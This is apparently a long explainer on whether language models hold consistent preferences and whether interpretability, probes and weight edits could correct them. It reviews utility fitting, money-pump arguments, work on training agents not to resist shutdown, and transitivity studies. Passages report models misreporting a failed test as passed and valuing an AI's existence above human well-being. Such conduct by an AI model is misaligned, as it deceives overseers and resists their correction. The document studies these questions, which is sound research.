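# Can learning systems be made to hold consistent preferences through interpretability and targeted editing?

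## What does it mean for a learning system to hold consistent preferences?

A learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples and rewards instead of from rules that a programmer writes out. Most such systems today are neural networks, and the most familiar neural networks are language models, which continue a text one small piece at a time. If a user asks a language model which of two outcomes it would rather see, it will usually pick one. When the picks follow a pattern, researchers call the pattern the model's preferences. (Machine learning also uses the word for the ratings that people give a model's answers so that developers can train on them. Those are the raters' preferences, and they may differ from the model's own pattern of choice.)

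Interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained networks. Its methods might let researchers find what produces a system's inconsistent choices and change it so that the system chooses consistently. Whether that is possible depends partly on what "consistently" means.

### From input to choice

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a stored number, called a weight, and adds up the results. If the inputs are 3 and 4 and the weights are 2 and −1, the unit outputs 2. The numbers that pass through the network as it processes an input (here 3, 4 and 2) are its activations. The activations change with the input, but the weights stay the same until someone trains or edits the network. Between the sums, the network applies a non-linear step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Without this step, the whole chain would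 be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

Language models use a design called the transformer. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each vector then passes through dozens of layers, and each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running vector at each token is called the residual stream. Parts of each layer also carry information from one token to another, so by the end of a question with two options, the last token's vector can hold information about both. After the final layer, the model converts this vector into a score for every possible next token, and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then either samples from these probabilities or picks the most likely token. If "A" scores one point higher than "B" and every other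 token scores far below both, the probability of "A" is $e/(e+1)$, or about 73%.

Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them so that the outputs score better. Nobody writes preferences into the model, and it has no labelled entry where an engineer could look one up. Researchers can instead look for a direction, which is a vector in the space of activations along which some property increases, such as how strongly the model favours an option. The model's design doesn't guarantee that such a direction exists.

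### Preferences and utilities

In decision theory, a preference relation records, for options $x$ and $y$, whether a system prefers $x$ (written $x \succ y$), prefers $y$, or is indifferent ($x \sim y$). Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, call preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if one of those three relations holds for any two options. They are transitive if a system that prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$ also prefers $x$ to $z$. When preferences over a finite list of options meet both conditions, each option can be given a number, its utility, such that $U(x) > U(y)$ exactly when $x \succ y$. Only the order of the utilities matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 5, 0 describe the same ranking.

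Actual choices are noisy. Mazeika and colleagues therefore put the same pair to a model many times, in both orders, and count how often each option wins. They then fit a utility to each option as a bell curve with its own mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For any pair, what counts is the gap between the two means, measured against their combined spread:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

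The fitted chance that the model picks $x$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $d$. If two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the better option about 84% of the time. When no set of means and variances fits the counts well, no single ranking accounts for the choices.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) uses a stricter definition. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. A model that picks X 84% of the time has a fairly clear preference under the first definition and none under the second. Both definitions concern only behaviour, so neither requires the system to feel or want anything.

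### Five demands

People who ask for consistent preferences may be asking for any of these:

1. No cycles among the options. A model that picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea fails.
2. The same choice under different wording and order. A model fails if it would save the library when the library is option A, and the museum when the museum is option A.
3. The same choice across roles and contexts. A language model normally answers in the persona, or character, of a helpful Assistant. As the Assistant it might choose an honest deal over a profitable one, and then choose the reverse once a user has asked it to speak as a stockbroker.
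4. Persistence through further training. A developer trains a cautious model further on legal contracts, and afterwards it picks fast plans over safe ones, although no contract had anything to do with either.
5. Agreement between what is stated and what is done. Asked in the abstract, a model picks admitting a failed test over hiding it. In the middle of a programming job it reports that the test passed.

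A system can meet some of these demands and fail others. A model might rank a hundred outcomes without cycles in both English and French, but in opposite orders. More consistency is also not always better. If a user wants a villain's lines for a play, the villain should choose differently from the Assistant, so the demand about roles has to be limited to changes that ought not to matter. Persistence also has a drawback, since a developer who discovers a bad preference will want further training to remove it.

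A system could also meet all five conditions and still have terrible preferences. The standard example, which Thornley also uses, is an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world. It ranks every outcome by that number, so its preferences contain no cycles. It could give the same ranking in any wording or role, keep it through retraining, and say openly what it is doing. Mazeika and colleagues found cases among real language models whose choices fitted a utility function well but placed an AI's existence above human well-being. Making a system's preferences consistent doesn't make them good, and it could make bad preferences more dangerous.

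### The money pump

The classic argument for the first demand is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any option for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B, charging $1 each time, and the agent accepts every offer. It now holds A again and is $3 poorer, and the trader can start over.

The story assumes that the agent cares enough about each swap to pay for it, that its preferences stay fixed as it loses money, that someone is there to make the offers, and that the agent takes each offer without looking ahead. Suppose the agent knows all three offers in advance, and that the trader leaves after any refusal. It can see that accepting the second offer would lead to the third and so back to A, which it likes less than C, which it holds after the first trade. It therefore stops after one trade,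 1 poorer but holding something it prefers to what it had. Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore requires that the agent end up paying for what it could have kept for free, even though it knew the whole decision problem beforehand. Pumping an agent with foresight takes a more carefully designed sequence of offers than the textbook one.

Cyclic preferences are a problem even when no trader is there to exploit them. If an agent with this cycle has to choose among A, B and C, it will always prefer another available option to the one it picks. This may be the more practical problem for anyone trying to predict or correct a system.

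Writers on AI safety have often gone further and concluded from such arguments that any sufficiently advanced system will act as if it maximised expected utility (the average of the utilities of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities), because otherwise it would throw away things it values. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reviewed the theorems cited for this claim and found that none establishes it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility maximisation if and only if they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, and two conditions on gambles, independence and continuity. It does not show that an agent that violates these axioms can be exploited. Money-pump arguments are meant to show this, but they rest on disputable assumptions about how agents behave.

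Thornley's main target is completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it has a preferential gap. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer one if it gains a dollar. Someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may stay torn even if the egg comes with an extra dollar. The second person has a preferential gap, so their preferences are incomplete.

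An agent with preferential gaps can also face a money pump. Suppose it can take the egg now or move on to a second choice, between the album and the egg minus a dollar. Since it does not prefer the egg to the album, it may move on. Since it does not prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, it may then take the reduced egg and end up a dollar worse off than if it had taken the egg at the start. Its preferences allow this but do not require it. To prevent the loss, Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. He argues that an agent can follow this rule without ever acting against a preference if it knows the coming offers, can reason backwards from them and has transitive strict preferences. The rule does not help the agent with the A, B, C cycle, because that agent's strict preferences are not transitive.

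Not everyone accepts the reply. Ryan Doody's *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* treats incomplete preferences as enough to leave an agent open to money pumps. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that preference gaps lead agents into strategies that are worse by their own preferences, and Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) offers theorems to show that this is false. Gustafsson objects that it is irrational to let preferences depend on the past. Thornley answers that a designer only needs the rule to be possible, whether or not it is rational. That seems right, but the rule needs a memory of refused options, and a language model that gets each question in a fresh conversation has none unless someone supplies it.

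### Gaps by design

Thornley wants gaps in an agent's preferences because of the shutdown problem, which is how to build capable agents that neither resist nor seek being switched off. If an agent with complete preferences is neutral about when it stops, making the longer run slightly more attractive is enough to make the agent prefer it, which gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. He therefore proposes agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent might prefer more paperclips to fewer when both runs end on Tuesday, but no number of paperclips would make it always choose a run ending on Wednesday over one ending on Tuesday. He argues that this agent would therefore allow shutdown, even though it prefers more paperclips.

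No ordinary utility function can describe this pattern. In Thornley's ice cream example, a person may have no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Such a function would have to assign pistachio the same utility as each of the mint flavors, so the two mint flavors would also have equal utility.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried to train the pattern in. In one of their prompts a language model controls an agent that can reach a coin worth 2 before its time runs out, or press a button for more time and reach a coin worth 4. An agent that simply counted coins would always press the button. The training reward instead pays for the best coin available at the chosen length, multiplied by a factor that shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same length:

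$$r = \lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $c$ is the coin's value, $m$ is the most that the agent could collect at that length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $i$ is the number of the current round, and $a$ is the number of times the agent has already chosen that length. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long one twice has its third reward multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses long again and by about 1.11 if it chooses short. The agent cannot observe its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose between the lengths at random and then collect the most valuable coin it can at the chosen length.

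The trained model scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality, which Cullen and colleagues measure as the entropy of its choice of length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a split of roughly 62 to 38 still scores 0.96, though Thornley's argument needs only that the choice be properly random. Usefulness is the share of available coins the model collects given the length it chose, so an ideal agent in the example gets full marks even though it averages 3 coins where an agent that only maximises coins gets 4. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that solutions developed for this problem greatly reduce performance. Thornley would reply that in the wider world, where an agent can rarely control how long it runs, it would maximise expected utility while treating the probability of each length as fixed. The scores come from a small text puzzle, so they cannot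 settle this disagreement.

Researchers also disagree about whether random choice is the right thing to train. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* argues that an agent has a real gap in its preferences between two things only if it won't trade either for the other, and that choosing randomly between them doesn't show this. It also claims that incomplete preferences tend to become complete. Thornley points out in response that some choices have no status quo for the agent to keep.

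Measures of consistency should therefore not automatically require completeness. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign of emerging completeness. By that standard, a model trained to be neutral about how long it runs would score worse on questions about running time, even though it is doing exactly what its designers intended.

### Changing a preference from the inside

The reward in that experiment shaped behaviour from the outside. A more direct approach is to edit the system's goal, which John Wentworth's well-known blog post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes under the slogan "just retarget the search". He assumes that a trained AI contains an internal concept of something people would want it to aim for, such as what the user intends, and a general-purpose search process that can pursue any target it is given. An engineer would locate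 both and direct the search at the concept. Wentworth would not trust the plan with a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be fatal. A commenter on the post doubted the second assumption because training rewards efficient computation, so a network may rely on shortcuts specialised for its old goal that would not work for a new one. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to resemble the brain, proposed a related edit for systems in which one part models the world and another assigns a value to each thought. Once the system had learned the concept "human flourishing", an engineer would set the value of that concept very high, much as a person might become devoted to the moon after an idol praises it. Byrnes calls the plan mediocre and says he does not know whether it would end well.

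Today's language models have no such clearly marked search process or table of values, so researchers use cruder methods. One is steering, which changes activations while the network runs. If $h$ is the residual stream at some layer and $v$ is a direction, the operator replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change and a negative $\alpha$ reverses its direction. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the old behaviour returns when the operator stops adding the vector.

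A weight edit is a lasting change to selected weights. The engineer decides which part of the network matters for a choice and replaces that part's weights $W$ with $W + \Delta W$, computing $\Delta W$ to alter that choice and, ideally, nothing else. The last step of Wentworth's plan, to "directly rewire/set the input state of" the search, covers both something like a weight edit and something like steering.

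Cullen and colleagues fine-tuned their language model, meaning that they trained an already trained model further on a chosen set of examples. In fine-tuning, the engineer specifies the behaviour, and the training procedure determines which weights change, possibly all of them. The engineer therefore needs no theory of where a preference is located in the model, but also has little control over what else changes.

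## How consistent are language models' preferences today?

To make a model's preferences consistent, an engineer first has to know how inconsistent they are. Most researchers use forced choices to measure this. They describe two options, label them A and B, and tell the model to reply with only one letter. The model can't hedge, so every valid reply counts as a win for one option.

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. These form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so their software mostly chose pairs that it had rarely tested and whose estimated utilities were close. In most experiments they asked each question ten times.

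They fitted the bell-curve utilities introduced earlier to these choices. Statisticians call this a Thurstonian model, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. In the earlier example, with means 1 apart and variances of 0.5 each, the better option won about 84% of the time. If the better option's variance rises to 8.5 and the means stay the same, the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities triples and the figure drops to about 63%. A large variance therefore means that choices involving that option are less consistent. The option with the higher mean still wins more than half the time whatever the variances are, so the model can't describe a cycle in which each option usually beats the next.

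### Evidence for a single ranking

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open and 5 proprietary language models, all from 2024 or earlier. They drew random sets of three outcomes and computed how often a model's pairwise choices among them formed a cycle. Coin flips would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible results are cycles. The rate was below 1% for the largest models. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices also predicted its other choices more accurately in larger models.

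The cycle rate depends partly on how far apart the options are. Suppose three options have means of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. If the model makes each of the three choices independently, it produces a cycle about 4% of the time. If the means are 4, 2 and 0 instead, the rate falls to about 0.05%. A list that ranges from kayaks to asteroid strikes contains many wide gaps, so a low cycle rate on it is little evidence of how consistently a model ranks options of similar value.

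Gambles are a harder test because the spacing of utilities matters as well as their order. An even gamble between the best and worst of three options is worth the same as the middle option if their utilities are 3, 2 and 1, but much more if they are 100, 5 and 0. Mazeika and colleagues measured the utility of each gamble from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The difference was smaller in larger models, including for uncertain events with no stated odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

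The fitted utilities matched open-ended answers less closely. For example, the researchers asked which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum, and the model could name any painting. Across such questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That rate is far too high for the utilities to be meaningless, but a developer who used them to predict a large model's open-ended answers would be wrong in more than a third of cases.

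### What averaging over order hides

When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, picked whichever was option A. When Mazeika and colleagues raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in either order, and at $1,000 it took the car in either order. They concluded that always picking A is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. They therefore averaged over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split. Across many models, utility scores then fitted the choices much better.

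For the car, the interpretation is convincing, since a large enough change in the sum overrides the effect of position. But the recorded 50% doesn't describe the model's behavior in either conversation. A user who lists the car first gets the car every time. The model doesn't make the same choice in both orders, as consistency requires, and the averaged data don't show this. Similarly, if a model picks $x$ 90% of the time in one order and 30% in the other, the average is 60%, which looks like a mild and steady preference.

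Mazeika and colleagues also tested other changes that should not affect a model's preferences. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, renamed the options and placed the question inside a long programming task. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. However, they ran these checks mainly on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. A correlation over a long list also mostly reflects the large differences between options, so it can stay high even when many closely ranked options change order.

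### Changing the form of the question

Language models' answers to survey questions can depend heavily on how the questions are formatted. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five leading models of the time. They listed the same answers in ascending or descending order, and had the model reply with either a number or the text of the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers, on average, by more than the typical difference between countries among the people who took the surveys (a standard deviation of 0.114).

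Khan and colleagues then returned to one of the most widely quoted results of *Utility Engineering*. From GPT-4o's forced choices, Mazeika and colleagues had calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues compared the same 11 countries, but let the model answer on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose the middle in every comparison. When they removed the midpoint, a ranking of countries appeared again. (They averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they reproduced the broad finding and not the ten-to-one figure.)

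Khan and colleagues take this as a warning against treating forced choices as evidence of stable inner preferences. The warning is fair, but the forced choices were not arbitrary. Every pair of countries was compared in both orders, so a model that only favoured one position would have given the countries even scores. The neutral answer might also be a habit from training on sensitive subjects. Mazeika and colleagues remark that the model may deny favouring any country's people when asked directly. Which format matters more depends on whether the system can decline to rank lives, as a chatbot can, or has to choose, as it would when assigning the last ambulance.

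Testing whether a model does what it says requires comparing its general statements with its particular choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions, each with a set of concrete scenarios. They asked each general question in ten wordings to estimate how often a model endorses a principle, then counted how often its choices in the scenarios fit that principle. Their simplest measure is the absolute difference between the two rates. For example, a model that endorses taking fair gambles in nine wordings out of ten, but takes them in half the scenarios, scores 0.4. The average difference was 0.371 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

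In one scenario, GPT-4.1 had to choose a partner. As "Peter" it picked the more attractive candidate, and as "Kate", with the same looks and income, it picked the one who earned more. When the researchers asked why, it cited compatibility and didn't mention gender. The two choices are clearly inconsistent, but they are weaker evidence that the model's choices differ from its stated preferences, because the general question was whether people put looks before money, not which the model favours. The scenarios are also hypothetical, so a model's actions as an agent could differ from its answers to both the scenarios and the general question.

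Gu and colleagues dropped a third model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because about 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral. The size of the gap thus depends on what counts as an answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) later examined how the method of asking affects the gap.

### Several rankings in one model

Models could still have a single underlying ranking that different formats distort in different ways. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested that possibility in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, using seven open models with 7 to 35 billion weights. They used four tasks of 50 items each: which joke is funnier, which pedestrian a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They asked about every pair in both orders and under four prompts.

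Their test uses strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. For items $i$, $j$ and $k$, listed from the highest average win rate to the lowest, they measured the shortfall

$$\max\big(\max(p_{ij},p_{jk})-p_{ik},\,0\big)$$

and averaged it over all such triples. Some shortfall will arise by chance. To estimate how much, they fitted the best curve that turns the difference between two items' average win rates into a chance of winning, simulated 1,000 sets of choices from it and compared the shortfalls. The real choices almost always showed more. This remained true when they held the prompt and the order fixed. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and task that they list for this check, the typical excess was between about 1 and 9 percentage points.

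One violation was a cycle in which OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that such cycles come from several rankings, each consistent on its own. The idea comes from the theory of voting. Take three rankings, each of which governs a third of the choices:

| Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
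|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |

A beats B in two of the three rankings, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. Each option beats the next with probability 2/3, so the combined choices form a cycle even though no single ranking contains one. A Thurstonian model fitted to these choices would give all three options the same mean and predict an even split for every pair.

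To look for such rankings, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five:

$$P(x \succ y)=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+\frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{xk}-\theta_{yk})}}\right].$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of choices that ranking $k$ governs, $\theta_{xk}$ is the score of $x$ in that ranking, and $\alpha_k$ is the chance that the model effectively flips a coin. The last fraction is the Bradley–Terry model, which is similar to Thurstone's but has a slightly different curve. The researchers then converted the shares into an effective number of rankings. Two equal shares count as 2 rankings, and shares of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4.

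| Model | Pedestrians | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64† | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49† | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97† | 1.00 | 1.11 |

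Chawla and colleagues flag the four values for poor convergence, which means the fitting procedure did not settle reliably on an answer. Values near 5 are also rough, because the method was less accurate at recovering the right rankings from artificial data that contained five. For comparison, human answers about the pedestrians gave a value of 2.57.

The researchers held back a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture usually did at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for the pedestrians and half-lives, and small or absent for the jokes and cities.

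A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. Cities have only one correct order by population, but describing the choices of four of the seven models took two or more rankings. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings, which together accounted for 41% of its choices, and forty-first in its main one. That looks like muddled knowledge about Denver. In the pedestrian choices, by contrast, Gemma 4 31B had one clear ranking, which favored protecting children and pregnant women and resembled the most common human ranking.

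The evidence against a single ranking is also less decisive than it looks. Chawla and colleagues say their test covers Thurstone's model, but it covers only versions in which every option has equal noise. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own variance. If A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 8.5, 0.5 and 0.5, then A beats B 63% of the time, B beats C 84% of the time, and A beats C 75% of the time. The test requires A to beat C at least 84% of the time, so these preferences fall 9 points short even though they come from a single ranking. Unequal noise can't explain an outright cycle like the one with the athlete, but the average shortfall combines both kinds of violation.

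In some cases, their own results suggest a cause other than multiple rankings. OLMo 3 7B violated the condition on half-lives, typically by nearly 8 points, yet the mixture had just one ranking for that model. Bias towards particular labels could contribute. The researchers named the options with random letters, but their published procedure draws the letters only once per pair, and they didn't repeat the test with the letters held fixed. They also acknowledge that they can't fully separate multiple rankings from noise correlated across comparisons. The choices look as if they came from several rankings, but the researchers make no claim about mechanism, and whether anything inside the network corresponds to those rankings is an open question.

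### Moral choices, one set at a time

A test of moral choices found less support for mixtures. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of short stories and asked which was morally worse. Each story violated one of seven principles, such as care for people's physical well-being, fairness or loyalty. The researchers sorted the stories into six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders. This gave them 60 sets of choices, one for each combination of model, severity level and order, with 21 pairs in each.

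They read the probabilities that the model gave to "1" and "2" as its first token, instead of collecting repeated answers. Repeating a prompt would return the same probabilities, so sampling noise could not cause a violation.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fitted a single ranking. Random choices among seven options would do so only about once in 400 tries. But the model chose the higher-ranked option with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of which came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The choice probabilities fitted a mixture of rankings in only 13 sets.

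A mixture has to obey

$$P(x \succ y)+P(y \succ z)-P(x \succ z)\le 1.$$

If every ranking puts $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$, every ranking also puts $x$ above $z$. So a model that always picks $x$ over $y$ and $y$ over $z$, but picks $x$ over $z$ only half the time, breaks the rule. The three rankings in the voting example reach the limit exactly, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A mixture therefore can't produce a cycle in which each option beats the next 90% of the time, however many rankings it contains.

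The two studies conflict less than these numbers suggest. Every mixture that Chawla and colleagues could fit would also pass this test, but they tested whether several rankings predict choices better than one. Wasson and colleagues tested whether any mixture reproduces the choices, which is a much stricter standard. Chawla and colleagues also pooled counts over prompts and orders before fitting their mixtures, so some of their rankings may reflect different ways of asking the question.

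In the moral test, reversing the pairs changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast judged the violation of physical care to be the worst of the seven, but judged it the second least bad when the same stories were in reverse order.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all severities and orders, four of the five models had a consistent ranking. All four put physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets. Some variation between sets is reasonable because the stories differ, and human raters had judged the physical care stories to be more severe than the loyalty stories at every level. But differences between stories can't justify a change caused by order alone. The researchers switched off reasoning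 in every model, and models that reason before answering might be more consistent.

### Why both pictures can be right

A model can have a good overall ranking and still make many inconsistent choices. Most of the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* differ greatly in value, so one number per outcome can predict most choices. Fifty jokes or fifty pedestrians are much more alike, so small effects of wording, position or context can change which one the model chooses.

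The studies also set different standards for consistency. If a model chooses A over B 63% of the time, B over C 84% and A over C 75%, its majority preferences contain no cycle. But it fails strong stochastic transitivity, which would require it to choose A over C at least 84% of the time. Averaging over the order of the options widens the difference. This averaging makes sense for measuring what a model tends to favour across many conversations, but a user sees one conversation, with the options in one order.

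The evidence still supports the claim that larger models make more orderly choices than smaller ones, at least over broad lists of outcomes. It doesn't show that a model applies the same ranking every time someone asks. It also leaves open how the strongest current systems behave, since Chawla and colleagues tested fairly small models and Wasson and colleagues tested larger ones without reasoning.

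### What would an engineer edit?

If a model had one preference ranking, an engineer could look for the activations that encode its utilities and change them where the utilities are wrong. But when a model has several rankings, successfully editing one can leave the others unchanged.

An engineer could remove the cycle formed by the three earlier rankings by changing A, B, C into A, C, B. C would then beat A, A would beat B, and C would beat B, each in two of the three rankings. The combined choices would even satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. But a third of the choices would still follow B, C, A, which puts B first, while the combined ranking puts B last. The repair would look complete in a test on averages, so the engineer would have to check the choices under each prompt and order separately to find this conflict.

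There may also be no separate rankings to find. When a model answers with a single letter, the network computes one set of probabilities from the prompt and the software samples from them, without having to select a ranking first. If a model reasons before answering, its early tokens could commit it to one point of view, and a different sample could commit it to another. The apparent rankings might then be effects of wording and position on a single calculation. For GPT-4o's choice between a car and $3,000, changing the utility of the car would only move the price at which the model becomes indifferent. To get the same answer in both orders, an engineer would have to weaken the effect of position. For DeepSeek's answers about cities, the engineer would have to correct what the model has learned about Denver.

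## Can a model's preferences be read from its internal activity?

To correct a preference inside a network, an engineer first has to find activations that represent it. Most attempts follow *Representation Engineering* (2023) by Andy Zou and colleagues, which treats properties such as honesty as directions in a model's activations. Researchers can measure these directions while the model runs, then strengthen or weaken them. The simplest way to find a direction is to run the model on two contrasting sets of inputs, average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. For preferences, researchers can also search more directly for the direction that best predicts the utilities already fitted to the options.

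### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations. Its prediction of an option's utility is

$$\hat{u} = w\cdot x + b,$$

where $x$ is the model's activations at one layer and one token as it processes the option, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. If $x = (2, -1, 0.5)$, $w = (0.5, 1, 2)$ and $b = 0.3$, the predicted utility is 1 − 1 + 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. These weights belong to the probe, and the network itself stays as it was. They also form a direction. Among all changes to the activations of a given size, a change along $w$ raises the predicted utility the most.

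Researchers usually choose $w$ and $b$ by ridge regression, which minimises

$$\sum_i (u_i - w\cdot x_i - b)^2 + \alpha \lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The sum adds up the squared errors over all the options, and the last term penalises large weights. Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, for example, has 5,376 numbers in its residual stream at each token. With only 4,000 options to fit, a probe without the penalty could generally match any list of utilities exactly, even a random one. A probe should therefore be judged by how well it predicts the utilities of options it was not fitted to.

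Mazeika and colleagues fitted probes of this kind to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as accurately as utilities fitted directly to the choices. They concluded that the models contain representations of utility.

Probes can also help people who only want better judgements from a model. Developers often use language models to grade texts, and the grades contain biases. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues fitted probes to the differences between contrasting pairs of prompts. Across models from four families, the probes consistently did better than traditional methods.

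### What a good prediction can hide

Suppose a model tends to choose maths problems and reject requests for help with fraud. A probe that detects equations and criminal vocabulary will predict its choices well, even if nothing in the network encodes how much the model favours an option. Steering the model along the probe's direction might only make it write more about maths.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how much of the published evidence from probes could be produced by wording alone. He used static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. He represented each sentence by the average of its words' vectors, which ignores word order and doesn't require a neural network to process the sentence. He then repeated several published analyses with these averages in place of a language model's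 activations.

One of these analyses examined a "pain direction" that Tagliabue and colleagues (2026) had reported in 25 language models. For a randomly chosen pain sentence and control sentence, the static vectors score the pain sentence higher 85 to 88% of the time, compared with 91 to 100% for the language models. Much of the result can therefore be reproduced without a language model. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reports a similar warning sign. In the language model it examined, a probe could separate pain from pleasure perfectly from the first layer onwards, as one would expect if the wording alone were enough to tell them apart.

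Barenholtz also found that probes can achieve high accuracy by sorting items into groups. Probes on Llama-2-7B, an older model from Meta, predict where places are on the map with an $R^2$ of 0.88, meaning they account for 88% of the variation. But using the average position of each place's country as the prediction scores 0.96 or higher. Within countries, the probes' latitude predictions correlated with the true latitudes at only 0.35. A probe for preferences could likewise score well by predicting that the model prefers maths to fraud, while poorly predicting which of two maths problems the model would rather solve.

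### Three tests for an evaluative representation

An evaluative representation is an internal state that encodes how favourable an option is to the system, as opposed to what the option is like. Representing ice cream as good is evaluative, and representing it as cold is descriptive. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for such a state in Gemma-3-27B and in Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger open model from Alibaba. They required a candidate direction to pass three tests:

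1. It predicts what the model prefers across different tasks and contexts.
2. Its score for a task changes when the model's evaluation of that task changes.
3. Steering along it changes what the model chooses.

The options were 6,000 tasks from five public collections, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition maths problems and harmful requests. The model saw two tasks at a time, in random order, and chose which one to complete. The researchers then used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit a utility for every task from these choices.

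Next they gave the model each task alone and recorded the residual stream at the end of the user's message. They used 4,000 tasks to fit the probe, 1,000 to set the ridge penalty, and another 1,000 for testing. The test utilities came from a separate round of choices. The model had no instructions about which character to play, so it answered as the Assistant.

Each recording contains only one task, so the probe can't pick up a choice the model has already made between two tasks. A reader of an earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, had raised a similar possibility, that the probe might detect whichever text the model was likely to write about next. The author replied that the probe is never given a pair of tasks.

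### Predicting choices

The table shows the correlation between the probe's predictions and the measured utilities. To test the probe on held-out topics, Gilg and colleagues sorted the tasks into 14 topics. They fitted the probe on 13 topics, predicted utilities for the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic.

| Model | Held-out tasks | Held-out topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
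| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

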